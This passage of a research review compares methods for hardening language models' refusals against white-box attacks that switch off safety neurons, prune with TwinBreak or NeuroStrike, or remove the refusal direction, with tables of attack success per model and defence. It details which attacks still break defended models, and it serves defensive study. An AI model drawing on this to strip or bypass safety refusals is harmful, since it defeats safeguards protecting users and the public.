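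| Instructions in images, original | 267 | 228 |
| Instructions in images, DRAA | 42 | 187 |
| NSFW, original | 283 | 243 |
| NSFW, DRAA | 14 | 237 |

DRAA made the intact LLaVA much safer, but almost all of this improvement disappeared when the safety neurons were switched off. On the NSFW test, training prevented 269 unsafe responses with the neurons on and 6 with them off. The new refusals evidently depended on neurons that the scores could find. The proof doesn't rule this out, even if its assumption is correct, because it covers the neurons that the developer locked before training, while the ablation removes the neurons that rank highest after it.

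A shortage of mined failures may have contributed. The filter requires a safe response from the intact model, and the original LLaVA refused only 1.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of refusal and over-refusal, so ablation would have had few refusals to break. But this doesn't explain why DRAA improved the intact model so much. On the image instructions, the intact model gave 265 unsafe responses after ordinary safety training and 42 after DRAA.

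### Did independent refusal signals cause the improvement?

Li and colleagues tested the parts of DRAA separately on the 8B Llama model. They don't define the two middle versions in detail. Judging by the names and their conclusion, "static freeze" probably locks the neurons without using mined failures, and the unlocked version probably uses the failures without locking the neurons.

| Version | Unsafe, neurons on | Unsafe, neurons off | Accuracy on ARC |
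|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 70.6% | 57.6% |
| Static freeze | 0.6% | 23.6% | 57.3% |
| DPO without locking | 1.9% | 21.1% | 57.3% |
| Full DRAA | 0% | 3.5% | 64.3% |

On that reading, either part alone removes about two thirds of the unsafe responses, and the two together remove 95%. Even without locking, DPO reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 70.6% to 21.1%, so most of the protection in this model didn't require the lock. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO makes small changes to a very large number of neurons when it trains a model to avoid toxic language.

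Full DRAA scored seven points higher than the other three versions on ARC, a set of school science questions, although Li and colleagues describe the scores as stable. It isn't clear why locking some neurons and learning to refuse harmful requests would improve a model's answers to science questions. DRAA also had the highest ARC score on all nine text models, including a rise from 59.2% to 67.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. The full version may have differed from the others in some other way, such as its training settings or how it was tested. If so, that difference could also account for some of the fall from about 21% to 3.5%.

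Li and colleagues ran a "double-lesion test" on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find out whether other neurons had taken over, using the instructions written in images. They first switched off the same safety neurons in both the original and the DRAA model. Then they also switched off "activation-jump" neurons, which become much more active once the safety neurons are off.

| Switched off | Original, unsafe of 313 | DRAA, unsafe of 313 |
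|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | 209 | 81 |
| Safety neurons and activation-jump neurons | 253 | 169 |

The second ablation added 88 unsafe responses in the DRAA model and 44 in the original. Li and colleagues conclude that the activation-jump neurons help to restore refusal after DRAA. That is plausible, but the DRAA model also had more safe responses left to lose. It lost 88 of 232 (38%), while the original lost 44 of 104 (42%). By this measure, the DRAA model depended on these neurons no more than the original did. The neurons may belong to a backup that existed before DRAA, or the second ablation may have damaged the models more generally.

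About two thirds of DRAA's advantage also remained after the second ablation. The DRAA model gave 128 fewer unsafe responses than the original with only the safety neurons off, and 84 fewer with the activation-jump neurons off too, so most of its benefit in this test didn't depend on those neurons.

These numbers would be easier to interpret if Li and colleagues had run a control that switched off the safety neurons plus an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, about as active as the activation-jump neurons. If that had added far fewer than 88 unsafe responses, the case for a specific backup would be much stronger. They report no such control, here or in their main results, although Chen and colleagues had used random neurons from the same layers in their experiments on restoring safety.

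A developer could apply the same control to mining by collecting failures with random neurons switched off, training on an equal number of them, and comparing the result with DRAA. If the two worked equally well, the benefit would come from having unsafe responses to train against, regardless of their source. Random ablation breaks few refusals, so the developer would need to try many more requests or switch off many more neurons.

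The double-lesion test also reveals a weakness in the main results. When Li and colleagues recomputed the scores on the DRAA version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and removed the top neurons, the model gave 5 unsafe responses. When they removed the fixed set instead, it gave 81 on the same task. They caution against comparing the two experiments directly, and the fixed set may have been larger. Still, removing the fixed set did far more damage to this model's safety than removing the neurons the new scores selected.

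Recomputing the scores therefore may not find the neurons whose removal would do the most damage. Before training, the highest-scoring neurons were evidently important for refusal in many models. Training may have weakened that connection, so that refusal now depends more on neurons with lower scores. The counts in the main table could then be low partly because the attack switched off less important neurons. A developer could test this by selecting neurons in DRAA models for their estimated effect on refusal, instead of their activity, and switching those off.

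Li and colleagues also repeated the scoring and removal over successive rounds and found different neurons each time. They take this as evidence that the model keeps redistributing refusal. But a neuron already set to zero has no activation gap between harmful and harmless requests, so it can't score highly again, and every round has to select new neurons even in a model with no defence. The number of unsafe responses after each round would be informative, but they don't report it.

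### Over-refusal and other side effects

A model can get a low unsafe count by refusing everything, so Li and colleagues also ran XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

| Model and training | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 4.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training | 5.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SafeNeuron | 7.6% | 88.5% |
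| Qwen2.5-7B, DRAA | 4.8% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 3.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training | 4.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SafeNeuron | 5.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DRAA | 4.0% | 98.5% |

In each model, DRAA increased refusal of unsafe prompts by at least 18 points and over-refusal by 0.8 points, or two prompts. Using the model's own refusals as the better responses may be part of the reason, given the results in *Index SLM Technical Report*. The gain on unsafe prompts is larger than one might expect from pairs that the intact model already ranks correctly. Training on such pairs can evidently still change the model's behaviour, perhaps by making it more likely to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

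Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that DRAA preserves general ability. They assume that the loss on harmless requests changes by at most a constant times the size of the weight update, so a small update can do only limited damage. The same argument applies to any fine-tuning with small updates, and without a value for the constant, we can't tell how small the update must be. The benchmark scores are better evidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 73.6% to 81.9%.

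Scoring neurons on 1,000 samples took about 35 seconds and training took 12.7 minutes, with no slowdown in the finished model. These times exclude generating and judging two responses per request, which could easily take longer than training.

All of these checks used models with every neuron on, so they don't show how a DRAA model treats harmless requests once its top 3,700 neurons are off. It might answer them normally, refuse them all or produce broken text, and in each case it could have a low count of unsafe responses. Li and colleagues print several coherent refusals from ablated DRAA models, so broken text can't explain every success. Running the 250 safe XSTest prompts on the ablated models would show whether they still treat harmless requests differently from harmful ones.

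## Are mined failures needed, or is it enough to train around the neurons?

DRAA needs two responses and a safety judgement for every request before training can begin. Several other defences also locate safety neurons first, but they don't mine failures. They train on ordinary safety data with the neurons either frozen or switched off. If they protect a model as well as DRAA does, a developer doesn't need mined failures.

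### Neurons on or off during training

The most direct use of localisation is to strengthen the neurons it finds. SN-Tune, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains only the safety neurons. But an attacker who deletes a neuron also deletes whatever training added to it, and in tests by Xie and colleagues, SN-Tune gave almost no protection against ablation. With its top-ranked neurons switched off, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 279 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests without SN-Tune and 273 with it.

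SafeNeuron instead freezes the safety neurons and trains the others with DPO on ordinary safety pairs, so that refusal also develops elsewhere. This lowered the count for Qwen2.5-7B to 183. But the frozen neurons stay on during training, so the rest of the network can simply amplify their signal, as it can in DRAA.

SafeNeuron's protection also depends on how the attacker chooses neurons. The SafeNeuron version of Llama 3.2 3B gave 20 unsafe responses when the attack used the standard activation scores, 303 when it used the general pruning score Wanda, and 304 when it used gradients. The version trained with ordinary DPO gave nearly the same counts (22, 304 and 305), so freezing the neurons added no measurable protection in this model.

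Four other defences switch the neurons off while the model trains and turn them back on afterwards.

| Defence | What is off during training | Training data | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronGuard | 5% of each layer, reselected every 200 steps | Harmful requests with a fixed refusal, plus an ordinary task | Small LoRA corrections |
| Mask2Shield | One fixed set | 600 harmful requests with refusals, 600 harmless ones with normal answers | All |
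| Distributed safety alignment (DSA) | 8,000 fixed neurons, plus a random 15% of the rest | Harmful requests with refusals, harmless ones with normal answers | MLP blocks, about 75% of the model |
| Addition by Subtraction | A set that grows to about 5% of neurons | 1,000 ordinary safety pairs, plus harmless requests | All but the first and last layers |

In the previous section's toy model, the preference margin was 5 with the safety neurons on and −15 with them off. A defence that trains with them off is therefore training a network that complies with the request. The failure appears in the training loss, so the developer doesn't have to collect it first. NeuronGuard, Mask2Shield and DSA don't need an unsafe response either, because they only train the damaged network to produce a refusal.

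Addition by Subtraction keeps DPO, but switching neurons off changes what DPO responds to. Suppose that the reference model keeps all its neurons and has a margin of 5, while the model in training starts at −15. The margin has then "grown" by −20 before the first update. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times(-20))\approx 2.13$$

instead of 0.69, and the pair's weight in the update is 0.88 instead of 0.5. An ordinary safety pair, which the intact model already ranks correctly, has become an error for training to correct.

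The methods differ most in how they stop refusal from gathering in a new small set of neurons. Gao and colleagues keep selecting neurons again in NeuronGuard, so a neuron that takes over refusal may be off after the next selection. DSA relies on dropout, which switches off random neurons at every step. If $a_j$ is a neuron's normal activation, its activation during DSA training is

$$\tilde a_j=\frac{a_j\,k_j\,b_j}{1-p}$$

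where $k_j$ is 0 for the 8,000 fixed neurons and 1 for all others, and $b_j$ is 0 with probability $p=0.15$ and otherwise 1. A neuron outside the fixed set with a normal activation of 1.2 is therefore off 15% of the time and has an activation of about 1.41 the rest of the time. Its average stays at 1.2, but the network can't count on it for any particular token.

### Unsafe responses with the neurons off

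Xie and colleagues and Ying and colleagues tested their defences with the attack that Li and colleagues used on DRAA. As before, they reselected the neurons on each trained model. The table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 313.

| Model | SafeNeuron | DRAA | Mask2Shield | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 137 | 43 | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 151 | 51 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 183 | 26 | 35 | 9 |
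| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 5 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 114 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 54 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 7B | 23 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 69 | 22 | 1 | 3 |

DSA has fewer unsafe responses than DRAA on seven of the nine models, and Mask2Shield has fewer than DRAA on six. Mined failures are therefore not necessary for strong protection against this attack. The DRAA and DSA papers report exactly the same counts for the nine undefended models, which suggests a shared test set-up and makes comparing them fairer than most comparisons across papers. Mask2Shield's results come from a slightly different set-up, in which the undefended Gemma 7B gave 210 unsafe responses instead of 62.

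Ying and colleagues copied their figures for the SafeNeuron defence from its own paper, and the results for their tenth model suggest that the copied figures may not be comparable with the new ones. The original model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gave 80 unsafe responses with its safety neurons off. The copied figures for the SafeNeuron version are 270 with those neurons off and 257 with every neuron on. Safety training is unlikely to have done this much harm, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt format.

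DSA also did better than DRAA on one of the vision-language tests that gave DRAA the most trouble. When harmful instructions were written in images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 20 unsafe responses after DSA and 187 after DRAA. On the NSFW test, both defences failed once the neurons were off, with 231 and 237 unsafe responses. With the neurons on, DRAA had reduced the NSFW count to 14 and DSA only to 182. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DRAA did better on the instructions written in images, with 5 unsafe responses against DSA's 24.

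NeuronGuard's results come from different models and a different attack, NeuroStrike, which chooses neurons with classifiers much like NeuronGuard's own. Gao and colleagues report these attack success rates for models they also trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
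| Falcon3 7B | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

They also give a theoretical argument that the method must reduce an upper bound on the attack's success. Suppose a layer has $s$ safety neurons, the attacker can exploit each one independently with probability $\alpha$, and one success is enough. The chance of at least one success is

$$P=1-(1-\alpha)^{s}$$

If training switches off a share $\rho$ of these neurons, $s$ becomes $(1-\rho)s$ in the proof. With $\alpha=0.01$, $s=200$ and $\rho=0.8$, the chance falls from 0.87 to 0.33. The proof also requires the model's outputs to stay similar whether the neurons are on or off. In this example, the average divergence can be at most 0.14.

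The argument has two weaknesses. The released model has all its neurons on again, so an attacker can still reach the ones the proof leaves out. And if one success is enough, a model with more safety neurons is easier to break, even though spreading refusal over many neurons is meant to make it harder. The measured attack success rates are much better evidence for the method.

### Does it matter which neurons are off?

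Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the control missing from Li and colleagues' experiments, removing randomly chosen neurons instead of safety neurons. For Addition by Subtraction, they ranked the safety neurons and froze them all. They removed the top fifth before training and another fifth every 200 steps, so the whole set was gone by step 800. After training, they restored all of them. The control removed the same number of neurons on the same schedule.

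They then attacked each version of Gemma 2 2B with TwinBreak, which prunes neurons in five rounds and selects them with the same scores used in training. The StrongREJECT evaluator rates each response from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing help). They kept each request's highest score from the five rounds, and the table shows the average of these scores across requests.

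| Training | Harmfulness score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2% |
| DPO alone | 0.52 | 7% |
| DPO, random neurons removed gradually | 0.50 | 6% |
| DPO, all safety neurons removed at once | 0.38 | 3% |
| DPO, all removed at the start and gradually restored | 0.31 | 3% |
| DPO, safety neurons removed gradually (full method) | 0.23 | 4% |

DPO alone accounts for 0.19 of the total 0.48 fall, or about 40%. Removing random neurons as well barely lowers the score further, but removing safety neurons on the same schedule lowers it from 0.50 to 0.23. The choice of neurons clearly matters in this model and under this attack.

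The control is weak, though, because many random neurons are nearly inactive, and training without them may be almost the same as DPO alone. The attack also targets the same kind of neuron that the full method removes in training, which gives that method an advantage over the random version. A second attack with a different selection rule would have shown how much of the difference remains.

The gradual schedule seems to help too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's explanation is that removing everything at once damages the model, which then has to relearn refusal from a worse starting point. I am wary of the smaller differences in the table, because the results vary with training length in a way that is hard to explain.

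Training for one epoch gave a score of 0.45, the standard two epochs gave 0.23, and four gave 0.32. A gap like the one between 0.23 and 0.31 could therefore be due to chance.

The earlier comparisons of selection methods for DSA and NeuronGuard also show that the selection matters. When NeuronGuard used SafeNeuron's fixed selection, its attack success rate was 0.29, slightly worse than SafeNeuron's own 0.22. Training with the neurons off therefore gave no advantage when the selection was poor or out of date.

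But another result from Xie and colleagues suggests that the choice of neurons can matter less than the rest of the training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with masking alone, with dropout alone, and with neither. Under the standard attack, these three versions gave between 21 and 38 unsafe responses, compared with 9 for full DSA and 279 for the undefended model. The version with neither, which is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals with every neuron on, therefore prevented at least 241 of the 279, while ordinary DPO prevented only 34.

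One possible reason is that the DPO loss gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, while fine-tuning keeps making the refusal itself more likely. Another is that Xie and colleagues trained about three quarters of the model's weights. They didn't test these explanations separately.

### Other neurons, and more of them

A defence might protect a model only against the selection rule used in training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko checked this by attacking their models with NeuroStrike as well as TwinBreak.

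| Model | TwinBreak, before → after | NeuroStrike, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 |

The protection carried over well to attacks with NeuroStrike in Gemma and the larger Llama. In Qwen3-4B, NeuroStrike still reached half its original score, although TwinBreak had become weak. Developers who tested only with TwinBreak would have thought this model much safer than it was.

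DSA held up well under the two attacks that defeated SafeNeuron in Llama 3.2 3B. The model gave 9 unsafe responses under the Wanda attack and 15 under the gradient-based one, compared with more than 300 before training. However, removing the refusal direction, another white-box attack, still broke the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B.

Mask2Shield also withstood a different attack, TwinBreak. Ying and colleagues retrained four models for this test. After five rounds of pruning, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 0% for the defended Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for the defended Llama 2 7B. Without a defence, the average was about 96%.

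An attacker can also remove more neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran TwinBreak for 15 rounds instead of 5, which removed about 15% of the neurons.

| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | Undefended, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

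After 15 rounds, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the undefended models after 5 rounds. But they had more than doubled in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B. Part of the increase is automatic, because each request keeps its highest score so far and extra rounds can raise that score but not lower it. Heavy pruning can damage a model's ability to give useful answers, which would keep the score low for a reason unrelated to refusal.

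Redundancy of one kind doesn't guarantee redundancy of another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a model to have several independent refusal directions instead of spreading refusal over neurons. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the residual stream, and train the model to refuse without it. They then look for the next direction and repeat the process up to ten times. At every step they remove all the directions found so far:

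$$h\;\rightarrow\;h-QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. With a single direction, this is the operation Arditi and colleagues used. On harmless requests, Coalson and Hong remove nothing and train the model to stay close to the original.

They also tested the defended model against neuron ablation. Ablation produced an attack success rate of 88% in the original Llama 3 8B, with a 13% drop in accuracy, and 78% in the defended model, with a drop of nearly 25%. The defence made the attack reduce accuracy more but prevented few of the failures. The new directions may be independent in the residual stream but still depend on many of the same neurons, since one neuron's output vector can contribute to several directions.

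Results look better for an older defence, DeepRefusal, but at least part of its resistance to pruning may come from refusing too much in general. DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse while a single refusal direction is removed at random layers and tokens. In tests by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, it reduced the TwinBreak score for Llama 3 8B from 0.81 to 0.25 and the NeuroStrike score from 0.84 to 0.06. The model also refused 48 of 100 harmless prompts.

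### Side effects

Addition by Subtraction had little effect on over-refusal. The rate rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma 2 2B, stayed at 4% in Llama 3.2 3B, and fell in the other two models. This test is favourable because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 150 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and tested on the other 100. The harmless training pairs ranked a normal answer above a stock refusal, which directly trains the model not to over-refuse. General ability changed by a few points in either direction, and the largest loss was 3.7 points on ARC in Llama 3 8B. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points.

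Mask2Shield lowered accuracy most in Gemma 7B, from 33% to 26% on the maths problems in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% on GSM8K when fine-tuned on that task with NeuronGuard, compared with 65% when fine-tuned without a defence. Gao and colleagues measured task accuracy and attack success but not over-refusal, which matters for a method that trains on a fixed refusal.

They try to limit the loss of accuracy by adjusting the updates. At each step, they compare the gradient for the task with the gradient for safety. If the two conflict, they choose one at random, $g_1$, and remove the part that opposes the other, $g_2$:

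$$\hat g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

The update is then $\hat g_1+g_2$. To first order, this always helps the objective behind $g_2$, but it can still hurt the one behind $g_1$, because $g_2$ is unchanged. Choosing at random which gradient to change spreads the harm between safety and the task over many steps but doesn't remove it.

Xie and colleagues also tested their models on harmless requests after the attack, which Li and colleagues didn't do for DRAA. With the top-ranked neurons off, the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B still answered all the harmless requests, and the DSA version of Llama 3.2 3B answered 95%. Both models' GSM8K scores changed by about one point. Broken text or blanket refusal therefore can't explain the low counts for these two models.

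None of the methods needs much compute. Mask2Shield usually took less than an hour to train on one GPU. DSA took 14.6 minutes, slightly longer than DRAA, but it may well be quicker overall because it needs no mining.

### What mined pairs could still add

The results on the nine shared models form a grid with one combination missing. Each figure is the average share of unsafe responses across those models with the neurons switched off.

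| | Neurons on during training | Neurons off during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety data | SafeNeuron: 28.6% | Mask2Shield: 4.5%; DSA: 4.7% |
| Mined pairs | DRAA: 7.9% | Not tested |

Mined pairs and switched-off neurons may be two ways of showing the model the same failure, and either may be enough. DRAA keeps the neurons on, as SafeNeuron does, but has far fewer failures, and the mined pairs are the most obvious difference between the two methods. The test of DRAA's separate parts also supports this reading, since locking the neurons alone seems to have protected the 8B Llama model much less than the full method did.

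However, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this reading. It was trained on ordinary data with every neuron on, and gave at most 38 unsafe responses, compared with 183 for SafeNeuron and 26 for DRAA. The loss and the number of trained weights could therefore explain much of the difference between the columns. Besides its unsafe responses, DRAA differs from SafeNeuron in that its refusals come from the model itself.

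Those refusals may account for much of the benefit. Coalson and Hong compared training a model on its own responses with training it on responses fixed in advance, mostly written by another model. When Gemma 2 2B was trained on its own responses, jailbreak prompts succeeded 47% less often and the model complied with more harmless requests. A developer can collect such refusals without switching off any neurons.

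None of these studies compares equal numbers of mined and ordinary pairs under the same training. A fair test would use the same harmful requests in both groups, with the same refusals from the intact model as the better responses. The worse responses would come from the ablated model in one group and from an existing safety dataset in the other, matched for length and harmfulness. Training on each group with the neurons on, and again with them off, would include the combination that has not yet been tested. The attack afterwards should use several rules for selecting neurons, since Qwen3-4B looked well protected under one rule and poorly protected under another.

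## Would an attacker with the weights cause the same failures?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it, for instance by switching off neurons. An ordinary user of a hosted model can't, because they only send text and receive text. For this reason Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested only open models, and they regard the vulnerability of closed ones to such edits as unknown. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction.)

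A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a hosted model's weights by supplying training examples, but can't choose which neurons to switch off. An attacker can also alter stored weights by inducing hardware faults, though this is much less convenient than downloading the weights.

Gao and colleagues point out that a developer loses control of an open model once it is released, so any protection has to be in the weights by then. The unprotected weights must also stay private, as Truong (2026) says of a defence that hides the refusal direction in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. The same applies to DRAA and Addition by Subtraction, whose experiments used models with original weights that were already public. Someone who wants a Qwen2.5-7B that doesn't refuse can ignore the DRAA version and edit the original, so these defences could protect only models not yet released.

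### What people do to open models

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the methods people use in practice. It compared Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B with public versions that other people had edited to stop refusing. According to its public description, the edited Gemma was made by removing refusal directions layer by layer, and the description doesn't mention switching off neurons. Two examples can't show how common each method is, but they do show that people use direction removal on fairly recent models.

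The edit did little damage to Gemma's ability to analyse code. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.2% at finding vulnerabilities and from 19.3% to 18.5% at naming the type of weakness. The edited model did much better than the original when Li, Qiu and colleagues asked for repairs to 59 vulnerable Java programs, wording each request three ways. It produced a usable patch in 120 of 177 attempts, compared with 53 for the original. The original produced 32 usable patches with neutral wording but only 8 when the request contained cybersecurity terms. Only six patches from the edited model and two from the original passed every test.

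Some people who remove refusals may therefore want help with legitimate security work, and "attacker" is a poor name for them. The study measured only defensive tasks, so it doesn't show how often the edited models comply with harmful requests.

An attacker who wants harmful answers has reason to consider neuron ablation too. In tests by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, the neuron-pruning attack NeuroStrike got higher harmfulness scores than direction removal on three of four undefended models, including 0.89 against 0.70 on Qwen3-4B. Direction removal scored higher on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.80 against 0.50, but an attacker can try both methods and keep whichever works better.

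Fine-tuning is a third option. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a paper on defending against it, cites earlier work that removed a model's safety behaviour with a very small set of harmful examples. Fine-tuning takes some computing power, but the attacker doesn't need to locate any neurons or directions.

### Do the same requests fail?

Even if an attacker prefers another method, ablation failures could still be realistic if both methods break refusal on the same requests. Li and colleagues don't report which requests failed under each attack, but their totals put limits on the overlap. With its safety neurons off, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 279 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. With its refusal direction removed, it gave 299. At least

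$$279+299-313=265$$

requests must therefore have failed both times. This is a large overlap, but it says little about mechanism, because two unrelated attacks with such high success rates would also overlap on about 267 requests.

Llama 3.2 3B would be more informative. It gave 176 unsafe responses with the neurons off and 133 with the direction removed, so between 0 and 133 requests could have drawn unsafe responses under both attacks. If the attacks were unrelated, the overlap would be about 75. An overlap near 133 would suggest that both attacks break refusal on the same requests, while a much smaller one would mean that ablation is a poor guide to the failures direction removal would reveal. Li and colleagues could measure the overlap from the responses they already have.

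The answers to the same request may also differ. Switching off thousands of neurons can garble a model's text, whereas the edited Gemma kept most of its skill at analysing code. A developer who wants training data that resembles an attacker's output could remove a model's refusal direction and collect its failures, as Chae and colleagues did.

### Does DRAA protect against other attacks?

If training on ablation failures protects a model against attacks it wasn't trained on, developers can use those failures even if attackers would cause different ones. Li and colleagues tested for this protection with three more attacks. Two switch off 3,700 neurons, as the standard attack does, but one selects them with the pruning score Wanda and the other with gradients. (Li and colleagues describe the gradient attack in one passage as manipulating representations and in another as selecting neurons.)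 The third attack removes the refusal direction at every layer. They recomputed all three attacks on each trained model.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Ordinary safety training | DRAA | Llama 3.2 3B: original | Ordinary safety training | DRAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neuron scores | 279 | 245 | 26 | 176 | 22 | 12 |
| Gradients | 238 | 235 | 145 | 305 | 305 | 152 |
| Wanda | 87 | 64 | 43 | 303 | 304 | 93 |
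| Direction removal | 299 | 295 | 291 | 133 | 55 | 37 |

DRAA has the lowest count in every row, but it looks far stronger under the standard attack than under the other attacks. An attacker who switches off the same number of neurons but chooses them by gradient gets unsafe responses to almost half of the requests in both models. This supports the earlier suspicion that the standard scores miss many of the neurons that refusal depends on after training. DRAA still does much better than ordinary safety training under the gradient attack, so some of its protection remains when the neurons are chosen differently.

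DRAA has almost no effect against direction removal on Qwen2.5-7B, where the count falls from 299 to 291, a difference small enough to be chance. On Llama 3.2 3B the count falls from 133 to 37, but ordinary safety training already reduces it to 55, so most of the improvement doesn't require mined failures. SafeNeuron reduces it only to 113.

An attacker would use whichever method works best. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is direction removal, whether or not the model has the DRAA defence, so DRAA prevents only 8 of 299 unsafe responses. For Llama 3.2 3B, it is the gradient attack, and DRAA cuts its successes from 305 to 152.

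### Why more neurons may not help

A model can have many neurons that support refusal and still depend on one direction. To see why, split each neuron's output vector into a part along the refusal direction $\hat r$ and a part $u_j$ perpendicular to it:

$$v_j=c_j\hat r+u_j$$

The neurons together then contribute

$$\sum_j a_jv_j=\Big(\sum_j a_jc_j\Big)\hat r+\sum_j a_ju_j$$

Suppose a model refuses when the sum in brackets is at least 3, and three safety neurons contribute 1 each. Training then makes three other neurons also contribute 1 each.

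| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron on | 3 | 6 |
| Original safety neurons off | 0 | 3 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0 | 0 |

The trained model still refuses without its original safety neurons, but removing the direction deletes the contributions of all six neurons. For the model to keep refusing after that, later layers must also respond to something in the part perpendicular to the direction.

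This may be what happened in Qwen2.5-7B. But the defence may matter less than the model, because every version of this model Li and colleagues tested gave at least 291 unsafe responses under direction removal. DSA also failed against this attack in the same model.

### Better transfer from Addition by Subtraction

Addition by Subtraction, which gradually removes safety neurons during training and then restores them, did much better against direction removal. The table shows the average harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report. The last column gives the highest score among direction removal, NeuroStrike and five rounds of TwinBreak, since an attacker could use any of them.

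| Model | Direction removal, before → after | Best of three attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.79 → 0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.89 → 0.44 |

Direction removal became almost useless in three of the four models, although the training never removed a direction. This may be because the safety neurons write much of the refusal signal, so a model that has to refuse without them may learn to use other directions. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't test this explanation.

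The protection is weakest in Llama 3.2 3B, where even direction removal keeps about half of its original score. In Qwen3-4B, NeuroStrike remains the strongest of the three attacks. The protection from some older defences varies even more from attack to attack. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when they start to lead to harmful content, lowered the TwinBreak score of Llama 3 8B from 0.81 to 0.16, but lowered the NeuroStrike score only from 0.84 to 0.79.

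Li and colleagues count unsafe responses, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko average a harmfulness score, so their results don't establish that Addition by Subtraction transfers better than DRAA. An average of 0.30 could mean that 30% of responses were fully harmful and the rest harmless, or that every response was partly harmful.

The attacks probably differed too. Both papers removed the refusal direction from the original Llama 3.2 3B and used the same 313 requests. Li and colleagues found 42% of the responses unsafe, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report an average score of 0.57. No response can score above 1, so at least 57% of theirs scored above zero. Either Llama Guard 3 rated many responses safe that the other judge rated partly harmful, or the two teams' versions of the attack differed in strength.

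The papers also have only this one model in common. Running Addition by Subtraction on Qwen2.5-7B would show whether it can protect a model on which DRAA and DSA both failed.

### Building safety in during pretraining

The defences so far start from a finished model. Agnihotri and colleagues asked whether a model's original training data affects how well refusal survives direction removal. They used six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that other researchers had pretrained on different data:

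- unfiltered text
- only text that classifiers rated safe
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- the same mixture plus tags that mark harmful content
- the rewritten mixture plus conversations in which the model refuses
- all of these measures together

They also tested four widely used open models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit, and used GPT-5 to judge which prompts the model refused.

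The version with only rewritten passages refused the most harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusal conversations made refusals more durable, and the version that combined everything changed least. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal more widely inside the model, while training only on refusals leaves it fragile.

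Their experiment supports the first part better than the second. None of the six versions adds refusals alone, and adding them to the rewritten text made the model more robust. They also didn't measure how widely the safety signal was spread. With 50 harmful prompts per model and no error bars, small differences between versions could be due to chance.

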